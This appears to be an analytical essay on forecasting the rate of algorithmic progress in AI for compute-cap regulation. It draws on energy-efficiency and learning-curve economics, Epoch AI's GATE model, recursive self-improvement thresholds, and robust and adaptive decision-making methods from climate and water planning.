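An explicit forecast can also fail quickly and in public. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who now works at the AI evaluator METR wrote that their 14 January predictions about software engineering already seemed much too conservative a month later. Those predictions were about what models can do, which outsiders can test. Efficiency is harder to check because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used.

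But a visible number isn't necessarily well founded. Sue Wing and Eckaus call the AEEI a "fudge factor" because modellers can adjust it until the results look plausible to them. The IPCC quotes two economists who found little support in the literature for any specific value. A constant rate constrains a forecast only if the modeller takes it from measurements and doesn't change it when the results are unwelcome.

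### What the trend leaves out

Edmonds and colleagues observe that in a model with an autonomous energy efficiency improvement (AEEI), energy needs fall just because time passes, and nobody gives up anything to obtain the saving. In reality, efficiency improves because people respond to prices and do research.

Dowlatabadi and Oravetz (2006), in *US long-term energy intensity*, compared this assumption with American data from 1954 to 1994 and found them inconsistent. Löschel, citing earlier versions of the work, reports that the efficiency improvement linked to prices was about −1.6 percent a year up to 1974, while energy was getting cheaper, and about 1 percent a year afterwards, while it was getting more expensive. A modeller who extended the earlier trend in 1974 would have got the direction wrong at a time when oil prices had made energy forecasts important.

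Sue Wing and Eckaus found a different problem when they split the fall in American energy intensity into its parts. Before 1973 the saving came mainly from the economy shifting towards industries that need less energy, and after the oil shock it came from changes within industries. Once they allowed for prices and new equipment, they found that the remaining technical progress had on balance raised energy use. The usual 1 percent matched shifts in the mix of activities inside broad sectors better than it matched the technology it was supposed to represent. It could still give reasonable totals, but a government would have been wrong to read it as a measure of invention.

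The AI trend may have the same fault. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that, apart from better data, much of the measured gain may come from using a few scale-dependent methods on ever larger training runs. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If developers had moved from the smaller scale to the larger over a few years, an analyst who measured efficiency on each year's biggest runs would have recorded a fourfold gain, even though nobody had invented anything. If a legal cap had held every run at 10^15 FLOP, the advantage would have stayed at 6.3-fold.

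How much of the real trend this explains is uncertain. Epoch AI also points out in an early 2026 essay that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. Some progress would therefore probably continue under a compute cap. But analysts fitted the trend to years when compute was growing several-fold annually, and they have no comparable record of what happens when that growth stops.

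Restrictions on research raise the same difficulty. Barnett expects that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would need some research restrictions as well as a compute limit. We can't infer the effect of such restrictions on the rate of algorithmic progress from a period when research was unrestricted.

Assuming a constant rate of algorithmic progress can also conflict with other parts of the model. In Epoch AI's 2023 forecast, growth in training investment slows as spending approaches a maximum share of world output, but algorithmic efficiency keeps improving at its own rate until it nears a separate ceiling. If tighter budgets also meant fewer researchers and experiments, efficiency growth should slow too, and forecast dates after that point would be too early.

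### Forecasting a few years ahead

Supporters can accept these objections and still use the trend for short forecasts. If progress depends on spending, and spending grows steadily, then progress will grow steadily too, and time will be a good proxy for spending. Suppose that every fourfold rise in spending triples algorithmic efficiency. If spending quadruples each year, a model based on spending and one based on time both predict a 27-fold gain after three years. If spending only doubles each year, the spending model predicts about a fivefold gain, while the time model still predicts 27-fold.

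Anthropic's spending on compute is currently growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If no new restrictions are in prospect, an economic forecaster looking two or three years ahead has decent grounds for extending the trend.

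The rate could still change while spending grows as before. Genewein and colleagues think that progress may already be accelerating and that AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it further, so a constant rate may be too low. An assumed rate can also be too high. In energy modeling, *The Mechanisms for Autonomous Energy Efficiency Increases* (2004) found that the AEEI values then in use might overstate future savings. Because errors compound so fast in AI, a forecaster should expect to re-estimate the rate every year.

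Re-estimating the trend doesn't help a regulator who wants to know what a cap on training runs would do to algorithmic progress. The cap would end the growth in compute that underlies the measured rate, and data from the new conditions would arrive only after the rule took effect.

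## The case for making progress depend on investment and policy

To predict how a cap on training runs would affect algorithms, a model must link the cap to the research that improves them. Supporters of endogenous progress want modellers to write that link as an equation, so that changing spending, prices or law in the model changes how fast technology improves. Pasqualino, Peñasco and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling induced innovation for the low-carbon energy transition*, object that assuming a fixed path of progress leaves governments with a passive role, waiting for costs to fall.

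### Two ways to make technology respond

Most technologies improve for several reasons. *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change* (Coppens, Dietz and Venmans, 2025) gives the example of electric car batteries. Phone makers developed lithium-ion batteries for reasons unrelated to climate policy, and their work can make car batteries cheaper too. But cars need more capacity and power than phones, and manufacturers will meet those needs sooner if they build electric cars in large numbers. A modeller has to decide how much of the fall in cost to attribute to each cause.

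Learning by doing assigns the fall to production. The usual formula, which engineers call Wright's law, is

c = c₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output, meaning everything produced so far, c is the cost of a unit at that point, and x₀ and c₀ are the starting values. The exponent b measures how strongly cost responds. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by the same share every time. That share is the learning rate:

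learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20 percent, so a product that costs $100 at the start costs $80 after one doubling of cumulative output, $64 after two and about $11 after ten. Policy affects x because a subsidy that raises sales brings the next doubling forward. Coppens and colleagues cite learning rates of 42 percent for batteries, 32 percent for solar panels, 19 percent for wind power and zero for hydroelectric and nuclear power.

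The other mechanism is induced research. Suppose a factory spends $100 a year on electricity and $100 on labour for each machine. An invention that saves 10 percent of either is worth $10 a year, so the owner has no reason to prefer one over the other. If a carbon tax doubles the price of electricity, the electricity-saving invention becomes worth $20 and the labour-saving one is still worth $10, so the owner will move engineers towards saving electricity. Those engineers give up other work, and modellers disagree about how much that work is worth. In a 2004 climate model, David Popp, an economist at Syracuse University, set the opportunity cost of energy research at three times the money spent.

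Research models also need an assumption about whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder. In a 2012 model by Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors, existing knowledge makes new knowledge easier to find, so a temporary subsidy for clean research works so well that the best carbon tax can be very low. Coppens and colleagues point out that models of this kind cannot reproduce Wright's law, under which each further dollar of cost reduction takes more production than the last. In models of AI research, the assumption about past discoveries determines whether progress fades or speeds up.

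### What the energy studies found

*Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems* (Grubb, Drummond and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest survey of the evidence, covering over 200 papers that analysed original data. Popp co-wrote it, and his own reviews of the field draw mostly on studies that measure innovation by counting patents. The larger survey found that patenting rises with demand for cleaner or more efficient technology in industry, electricity and transport, with only a few exceptions. General energy prices, carbon prices and policies that build a market for one technology all had this effect. Costs also fell as cumulative investment grew, for almost every technology and period studied.

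These results come from two groups of studies that seldom overlap. Studies of prices and patents show that higher prices bring more inventions, but do not show that these inventions cut costs. Studies of learning curves show that costs fall as output grows, but do not directly test whether the growth in output caused the fall. Grubb and colleagues fill the gap with case studies and with work that breaks cost reductions into their parts, and conclude that large-scale deployment is the main cause.

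Energy may also be a poor guide to how strongly research responds to money. Grubb and colleagues report that information technology and pharmaceutical companies typically spend 10 to 15 percent of their turnover on research and development, while energy suppliers have traditionally spent less than 1 percent. A power company with a better turbine still sells the same electricity as its rivals, so it can't charge much more. AI developers can charge more for a better model, and investors fund much of their research in the hope that they will. If the comparison holds, algorithmic progress should respond to incentives more than energy technology has.

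### How far the mechanism changes the advice

Coppens and colleagues measured how assumptions about why costs fall affect climate policy. They estimated how quickly the cost of cutting emissions falls in 739 scenarios from 13 leading families of climate-economy models, first assuming that costs fall with time, then assuming that they fall with the total amount of emissions already cut. The second assumption gave a learning rate of 14 percent. They then used each estimate in the same small model to find the policy with the greatest net benefit.

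| | No technical progress | Progress with time | Learning by doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the last tonne worth cutting, 2020 | $191 | $140 | $213 |
| Emissions in 2030 (billion tonnes) | 39 | 41 | 30 |
| Emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes) | 39 | 32 | 26 |
| Warming in 2100 | 3.0°C | 2.5°C | 2.4°C |

If the cost of cutting emissions falls with time, it is better to wait, and emissions in 2030 are higher than they would be with no progress at all. If the cost falls with experience, early cuts both avoid damage and make later cuts cheaper. The government should then pay for the second benefit with a subsidy of about $70 a tonne in 2020, on top of a carbon tax of $143. Warming in 2100 is almost the same in both cases, but the policy advice for the first decade is nearly opposite.

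This result depends on the government's goal. When Coppens and colleagues imposed a limit of 1.75°C, learning by doing no longer raised the starting cost but made it 33 percent lower than it would be without progress. The limit forces such deep cuts that cheaper technology matters more than what is learned by starting early. Supporters of endogenous models therefore can't promise that these models will always favour acting sooner.

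Treating research as the cause of progress does not always change the answer. Coppens and colleagues prove that if research lowers the cost of cutting emissions, the best carbon tax, emissions and temperature are the same as if costs followed the same path without research, provided research costs little relative to the economy. The early action is in research. But the proof covers only the best policy. If a government cuts its research budget or sets the wrong tax, the fixed path no longer matches. A modeller can therefore use a fixed path to represent the best policy, but not to compare policies that would change the research.

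Despite this, most climate models still assume a fixed path for technical progress. Coppens and colleagues started with 87 models and kept the 22 families that were global, in recent use and built to estimate the cost of cutting emissions. Technical progress was exogenous in 13 of them and fully endogenous in four. In the other five, costs fall with use, but the policy is chosen without taking this into account, so the models omit the benefit of early action. One reason so few models capture this benefit is that doing so requires optimising over the whole period at once, which only eight of the 22 allow. Pasqualino and colleagues found six models with endogenous innovation among 24, but all 24 came from institutions in one research programme, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

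### Nordhaus's objection

In the scenarios that Coppens and colleagues used, time and cumulative emissions cuts rise together so closely that the researchers could not tell which mechanism was right or estimate a mixture of the two. The economist William Nordhaus, who created the DICE climate model, has argued that the same problem in real data makes learning look stronger than it is.

Suppose costs fall for two reasons. They fall by a share h each year because of outside causes, such as cheaper materials or discoveries in another industry, and they also fall with cumulative output, which grows at a rate g. The yearly fall in cost is then approximately

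h + b × g

Let h be 3 percent, g be 15 percent and the true b be 0.2. Learning contributes 0.2 × 15 = 3 percent a year, so costs fall by 6 percent in total. An analyst who regresses cost on cumulative output alone assigns all 6 percent to output and gets

measured b = (h + b × g) / g = b + h / g = 0.2 + 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.4

The measured learning rate is 24 percent, but the true rate is 13 percent. More data of the same kind won't correct the error. As long as output grows at a steady 15 percent, its logarithm is a straight line in time, so any mixture of the two causes that adds up to 6 percent a year fits the data equally well.

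The mistake does no harm to a forecast in which output keeps growing as before. It appears when a policy changes the growth of output, which is the case that endogenous models exist to handle:

| Growth of cumulative output | True yearly fall in cost | Fall predicted with b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2% |
| 15% | 6% | 6% |
| 30% | 9% | 12% |

An analyst who used the inflated exponent would overestimate both the benefit of a subsidy and the harm of a restriction. Causation can also run from price to output. People buy more of a product when its price falls, which again makes output look responsible for cost reductions it did not cause.

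The best reply is that the evidence for learning does not rest on the regressions alone. Grubb and colleagues say that costs are still linked to cumulative investment when researchers control for other factors. They also distinguish deployment, when governments pay for a technology at scale before it can compete, from diffusion, when it spreads by itself. Sales during deployment depend heavily on public support, so the link is less likely to come from cheaper products attracting more buyers. This answers the point about backward causation fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the outside 3 percent, which would continue during a subsidy programme too. The evidence that deployment lowers costs is strong, but a modeller should treat a published learning rate as a likely overestimate unless the researchers have separated it from a trend over time.

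AI researchers have the same problem with fewer years of data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main estimates. Staff numbers at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year, the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, and training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, the main training run on large amounts of text, roughly tripled each year. An analyst could explain the growth in algorithmic efficiency by any of the other three trends and get a good fit.

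If research effort and efficiency both triple every year, a regression gives a return of 1, meaning that efficiency grows in proportion to effort. But if a quarter of the yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, would have arrived anyway, perhaps from university research that the developers did not fund, the true return is 0.75. A regulator who used the measured figure would overestimate how much cutting developers' research budgets would slow progress. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far AI developers can replace compute with staff, using changes in the relative prices of the two, but their findings were inconclusive.

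### How GATE turns research money into better algorithms

*GATE*, the economic model from Epoch AI, adapts an equation that economists use for research in general. With A for algorithmic efficiency and I for yearly spending on software research, it is

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−φ) × Λ(A)

The constant θ sets the starting speed. The term I^λ raises growth when spending rises. The term A^(−φ) lowers growth as efficiency, A, improves, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. The factor Λ starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as A approaches a ceiling, the greatest efficiency researchers could reach.

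The default values make progress respond weakly to spending. Epoch AI sets λ at 0.14 and φ at 0.32, and starts the model in 2025 with efficiency growing by 70 percent a year. Doubling the research budget multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.14, or about 1.1, which raises it from 70 to about 77 percent. Each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a fifth, so spending would have to grow nearly fivefold per doubling to keep the original pace, even before the ceiling has any effect.

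Epoch AI's table of defaults sets the ceiling at 10,000 times the 2025 efficiency, although the accompanying text gives 100,000. With the lower figure, a hundredfold gain covers half the distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale and halves the growth rate. If spending had stayed at its 2025 level throughout, growth would have fallen to about 8 percent a year by then. Extending the 2025 rate would miss nearly all of this slowdown, but the size of the slowdown depends entirely on the chosen parameters.

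Some of those parameters are based on little evidence. Epoch AI based the response to research effort on data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records, which gave a figure of about 0.4 for human labour. It multiplied this by 0.35 to allow for the difference between adding money and adding researchers. For the ceiling, it combined a theoretical argument about image classifiers, an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs by the age of 30, and a judgement that the past decade's progress could be repeated. It calls the result "highly speculative" and lets users set the ceiling anywhere from 50 to 100 million.

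Spending depends on the rest of the model. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other investment to give people the greatest benefit over time. When AI automates more work, output grows and the planner can fund more research. Users can also assume that investors ignore part of the benefit that research brings to others, and vary that part to simulate a subsidy or a tax.

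*GATE* can also simulate a cap on large training runs, but its equation for algorithmic progress includes neither training compute nor the compute that researchers use for experiments. A cap can therefore affect algorithms only by changing how much the planner wants to spend on research. In practice, a cap could also directly reduce experiments or shift research towards methods that suit small runs, but the model does not represent either effect. The starting research budget also omits compute. Epoch AI set it at $5 billion a year by multiplying 50,000 researchers by a salary of $100,000, because it considers researchers' effort the main driver of progress. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs.

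Epoch AI lists further omissions in *GATE*. The model does not account for a shortage of training data, which may make its forecasts too optimistic. It has a single planner instead of competing companies, so it cannot show a firm holding back a model or rushing one out to beat a rival. It uses one number for all algorithmic gains, so it treats a method that reduces the compute needed for existing tasks in the same way as one that makes new tasks possible, and it ignores gains that depend on the size of the run. These omissions do not justify returning to a fixed path, which has the same gaps and also leaves out the response to spending. But *GATE*'s outputs, however detailed, are not measurements.

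### When AI does some of the research

AI raises a possibility that energy modellers rarely have to consider, because the technology may help to improve itself. Cunningham and colleagues begin with the research equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

new improvements per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is research labour and A is again algorithmic efficiency. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of L^λ × A^(−β). This is the equation in *GATE* with research labour in place of dollars and no ceiling. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find, and a constant number of researchers will produce ever slower growth.

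Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean progress that speeds up without any more people or chips. They express the condition for it with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. If better algorithms help research only by adding to existing knowledge, the elasticity of new improvements with respect to A is 1 − β, and acceleration requires it to exceed 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this elasticity is well below 1.

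AI adds a second route. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help find the next improvements. The strength of this loop is the product of its two steps, so the condition becomes

(1 − β) + (response of new improvements to capability) × (response of capability to A) > 1

If β is 0.5, for instance, the loop has to contribute more than 0.5 to bring the total above 1, where each gain brings the next one sooner. Below 1, progress fades unless staff or compute keeps growing. A government that stopped the growth of both would therefore eventually slow algorithmic progress if the total were below 1, but might not if it were above 1.

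Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on the condition by combining researchers, their AI assistants and experimental compute into one measure of research effort. The condition is then met if three quantities multiplied together exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because efficiency and effort both roughly triple each year. The second is the response of capability to efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a common scale using many benchmarks, and find that a model gains about 6.5 points when its effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The third is the response of research effort to capability. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate the value it would have to exceed, which is 1 / 6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort for each point on the index.

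If efficiency triples in one year, models gain about 7 points. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, compounded continuously, those 7 points triple it. In the past, developers had to triple their staff and chips to triple efficiency again. At the threshold, better models would provide that whole increase themselves.

The estimate of the loop's current strength comes from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. In 2026, engineers at the company reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, and multiplying through puts the loop at a little over half the strength it needs.

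Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because the engineers were estimating their own gains. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which is only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. Research also speeds up by less than the engineers do, because experiments need compute as well as labour. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which the benefit probably grew, so the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did.

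Other evidence also suggests that the loop is strengthening. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures something different from the 9 percent. If people did as much as before and Claude added 26 percent of the total, research effort would be about 1.35 times as large, far from fourfold. But people who supervise Claude may be doing less of the work themselves, or different work, so a modeller can't infer from the share alone how much the loop has strengthened. The share's rise within six months is more informative than its level, and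 is a good reason not to hold the 9 percent fixed in a forecast.

A loop that passes the threshold could also fall back below it. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, a one-time doubling of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They also cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found savings at low cost at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer.

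The 15 percent threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, which is the problem Nordhaus raised in another form. It comes from dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, so any error in either one changes it. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of the first, and putting each into their formula while research effort still triples every year gives very different thresholds:

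| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small runs | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest runs | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | The whole training process | 13% |
| 10-fold | The whole training process | 7% |

If algorithms improved tenfold a year while research effort grew only threefold, the estimated 9 percent would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But the tenfold estimate, the highest, covers the most recent years, when research effort was probably growing much faster than threefold. If effort also grew tenfold, the threshold would return to 15 percent. Developers know how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI assistants, but they have not published the breakdown that would show which case is closer to the truth.

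## The case for planning over a range of rates

Models such as *GATE*, in which progress responds to spending, replace one uncertain rate with several uncertain parameters. Supporters of planning over a range would not base a policy on any single rate, whether that rate is zero, the measured trend or the output of an economic model.

A small example shows how much depends on the rate. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. An outsider, meaning a developer whom the rules do not reach, has enough chips for a run of 10^24. The outsider has to wait until better algorithms cut the requirement 100-fold. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

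t = 2 / log₁₀(g)

The 2 is the size of the gap in powers of ten.

| Yearly gain (g) | Years until the outsider can train the model |
|---|---|
| 1× (no progress) | Never |
| 2× | 6.6 |
| 3× | 4.2 |
| 10× | 2.0 |
| 50× | 1.2 |

The example keeps the outsider's compute at 10^24. If that compute doubled every year, the wait at 10× algorithmic progress per year would shrink to about 1.5 years. Even with no algorithmic progress, the wait would be 6.6 years.

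### Scenarios and probabilities

The simplest way to use a range is to publish a table like this one, with a few rates side by side. Climate modellers present their scenarios similarly. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a summary of work at the RAND Corporation by Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), notes that choosing a few scenarios to stand for many futures can look arbitrary or biased. An official can also pick the most convenient row. Still, the table helps identify measures that are worth having in every row. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investing in such measures and advises against waiting for experts to agree, since they may disagree until events settle the matter.

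Alternatively, the modeller can attach probabilities to the rates and run the model on many random draws, as in the 2023 forecast of transformative AI. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, gave a best guess of 10× a year and an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×, based on estimates from years when training compute was growing. Both limits are a factor of five from 10×, so they fit well with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of g follows a bell curve.

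The outsider arrives within t years if log₁₀(g) is at least 2/t, where g is the yearly gain. Arriving within three years therefore requires a gain of at least 4.6× a year, and 73 percent of the distribution lies above that. The other chances are calculated the same way. The second row shows the chances if a cap on training runs halves the logarithmic rate, so that 10× a year becomes 3.2×.

| Chance that the outsider arrives within | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
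|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's range | 3% | 50% | 73% | 86% |
| Ho's range, with a cap that halves the logarithmic rate | Under 1% | 3% | 27% | 64% |

Reducing the distribution to one number would lose a good deal of information. The median is 10×, but high values pull the average up to about 22×. A modeller who put the average into the formula would expect the outsider after 1.5 years, six months sooner than one who used the median. The lognormal curve, which is used for convenience, also gives a 3 percent chance that g is below 1, meaning that algorithms get worse, but this hardly affects a five-year forecast.

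Now suppose the regulator can build a defence against the dangerous capability, for instance by securing the computer systems it could attack, and that this takes three years. The four approaches lead to very different advice:

| Treatment of progress | Rate assumed | Outsider arrives | What the regulator would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated algorithms only | 1× | Never | No defence is necessary |
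| Measured trend, lower estimate | 3× | After 4.2 years | Start within 14 months |
| Measured trend, Ho's best guess | 10× | After 2 years | The defence will be a year late |
| Progress that responds to the cap | 10×, cut to 3.2× | After 4 years | With the cap, start within a year |
| Range of rates | 2× to 50× | 73% chance within 3 years | A defence started today will probably be late, so look for a faster one or a way to buy time |

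The first row would mislead only a regulator who read the frozen baseline as a forecast. The fourth depends entirely on the assumption that the cap halves the rate, which is an illustration. The cap could reduce the rate by more or less than half.

Ho's interval comes from years of growing compute, so a modeller who applies it unchanged to a world with a compute cap assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the cap has no effect on algorithms. If growing compute explains most of the measured gains, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, the true range under a cap is lower than 2× to 50×, and it may also be wider. A regulator comparing a cap with no cap therefore needs two ranges, and the evidence for the range under a cap is much weaker.

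### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

Probabilities help only if the people making the decision accept them, and in climate policy they often don't. According to *Risk Management and Climate Change* (Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues, 2012), studies of climate change rarely agree on the distribution of possible outcomes, so standard cost-benefit analysis cannot properly rank the options. Lempert and colleagues use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases like this, where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the best model or the likelihood of future events.

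*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes robust decision making as a way to reach better decisions without better predictions. Analysts normally predict the future and then choose the best policy for it. In robust decision making, they start with a proposed policy, run a model on hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and search the results for the conditions under which the policy fails. They then change the policy to remove the weakness and test it again.

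RAND used the method to test a 25-year plan made in 2005 by the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a regional water supplier in Southern California. The plan relied on a large increase in groundwater and recycled water and left out climate change. In about 120 of 200 simulated futures, its cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. RAND's statistical analysis traced these failures to three conditions that did harm only in combination: rainfall dropped by 10 percent or more, less rain seeped into the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than planners expected. The agency could then discuss whether it was prepared for that combination without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

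Another of RAND's cases shows how assuming zero can decide a result. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, whether it cost or saved taxpayers money depended on how much, if at all, a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners after an attack if the law lapsed. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way to estimate this, so they assumed no compensation and concluded that the law cost money. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities, including compensation of anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, and found that the law saved money over a very wide range. The two agencies probably meant zero as a neutral assumption, but almost any other value would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

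A regulator can work backward through the example with the outsider in the same way. A defence that takes L years arrives in time if g is no higher than 10^(2/L), so a three-year defence fails above 4.6× a year, a two-year defence above 10×, and a one-year defence above 100×. With the cap that halves the logarithmic rate, the three-year defence arrives in time at rates up to about 22×. Officials who cannot agree on the rate can still discuss whether they are confident that it will stay below 4.6×. Published estimates reach far above that, so most officials presumably aren't confident, and they can move on to the cost of a faster defence.

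Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, applied this kind of reasoning to how far governments should count on learning by doing. They simulated an economy whose users choose between energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions and learn from one another's experience. In the simulation, wider use may or may not make a technology cheaper. They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology, and both together, and found no case in which subsidies alone were a workable response. The tax alone was best if wider use brought little benefit to others, and the combination was best if the benefit was large.

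They calculated the minimum probability a policymaker would have to assign to the large benefits to prefer the combination, without estimating the actual probability. That minimum was about one in three. Someone who puts the probability at 40 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent should therefore choose the same policy, even though they disagree a great deal about technology.

The same calculation is possible for AI. Suppose a one-year defence costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of damage if the outsider arrives within five years. The defence is worth building if the chance of that arrival is above 10 percent. Under Ho's distribution, the chance is 86 percent. Someone who thought Ho had badly overestimated progress, and put the chance at 20 percent, would still approve the defence.

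The method has rarely been tested rigorously. In the water case, RAND counted failures in futures that its own model generated, and 120 failures in 200 futures means a 60 percent chance of failure only if every simulated future is equally likely. Officials evidently found the analyses persuasive, since the agency adopted a revised plan and Congress renewed the insurance law. Neither outcome shows that the chosen policy performed better than the alternative would have.

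A robust plan, one that does tolerably at every rate from 2× to 50×, will usually do worse at 10× than a plan designed for 10×. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) examined when this loss is worth accepting. They simulated a town that benefits from polluting a lake but may push it past an unknown point at which algae take over, perhaps permanently. They compared the policy with the best expected result, the precautionary principle, and three versions of robustness: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, aiming for an acceptable result in most futures, and keeping options open. All three versions led to similar policies, which could be preferable to the policy with the best expected result when the uncertainty was deep enough and there were enough policies to choose from. The second condition matters for AI because, if a regulator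 can choose only between a fixed threshold and no threshold, analysis over many futures will show that both fail in some of them but will not produce a better option.

### Rules that change when a measurement crosses a trigger

Planners can get more options by writing a rule that changes as evidence arrives. In the water case, RAND kept the near-term steps of the 2005 plan but had the agency check every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand had exceeded a preset size, and act if it had. That change alone reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30. Adding some extra recycling and storage for dry years reduced them to 25.

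*Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time* explains that such a system uses signposts, which are indicators that planners watch, and trigger values, which are the levels at which they take the next step in the plan. London's flood defences work this way. Planners drew up the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2010 and reviewed it about ten years later. The review found that the sea had risen by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 to 2018, compared with an average of 1.43 millimetres a year from 1911 to 2018, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). A fixed plan based on the longer-term average would have underestimated the recent rate by a factor of 2.5. Under the adaptive plan, the measurement gave planners a reason to revise their recommendations.

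Several proposals would bring this approach to AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls for regulators with the resources to act early and rules that respond quickly to changing conditions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) would require companies to add safeguards if AI capabilities began to improve markedly faster than before. It can be hard to tell whether an acceleration comes from AI doing research or from extra compute, but the paper argues that either would warrant more safety measures, because risks from weapons, cyberattacks and job losses would also rise.

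The paper concedes that such a threshold can trigger only after progress has sped up, and presents this as a reason for all companies to accept it as a minimum. This limitation is more serious for AI than for flood defences because AI can change much faster. At the recent rate, the sea rises 3.6 centimetres in ten years, and engineers have decades to respond. At 50× a year, the outsider closes a hundredfold gap in 14 months. If the regulator needed a year of data to be sure that progress had accelerated, it would have two months left to respond.

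Suppose a regulator needs a year to build a defence and will start when the training requirement falls to a set level. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the trigger must be at least g × 10^24 FLOP for the defence to be ready by the time the requirement reaches 10^24. At 10× a year, that is 10^25, a tenth of today's requirement. At 50×, it is 5 × 10^25, half of today's requirement. If the regulator set the trigger for 50× and the true rate turned out to be 3×, the trigger would still fire after about eight months, so the regulator would gain only that much time by waiting.

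A halving of the requirement may also be too small to detect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a yearly gain of about 3.5×, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9× to 37×. With that much uncertainty about a full year's gain, regulators will struggle to say when the requirement has halved. If developers keep their best methods secret, that would delay the measurement further. A trigger is therefore most useful where progress is slow compared with the time a response takes. If algorithmic progress is fast, a regulator may do better to start preparing the response now and keep the trigger for the more burdensome step of putting it into force.

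### Losses that governments may not be able to reverse

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a deeper objection to waiting for a signal, because nobody knows what the signal would be. In his August 2026 analysis, he argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI without passing any visible point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a system's abilities before it is trained, or how to measure whether it could drive dangerous AI research by itself, so governments may discover the limit only after crossing it.

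Barnett lists 15 ways they could lose this ability and rates how easily each could be reversed. Five are "almost impossible" to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress, which he wrote might one day make a single consumer chip enough to train a dangerous model. Only four are reversible, including the political influence of AI companies. Governments can drop preparations that prove unnecessary, but if they wait and the danger turns out to be large, they may have no effective options left. Barnett concludes that policy should lean toward caution and that governments should act before the evidence is clear. In the example, he would plan for the outsider who arrives after 1.2 years, even though the best guess is two.

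The argument is strongest for the measures Barnett recommends, which include tracking existing chips, building location checks into new ones, requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, and opening talks with China. None of these stops anyone from training a model, and all would help however fast algorithms improve. Barnett says they would cost relatively little today, though he gives no estimate.

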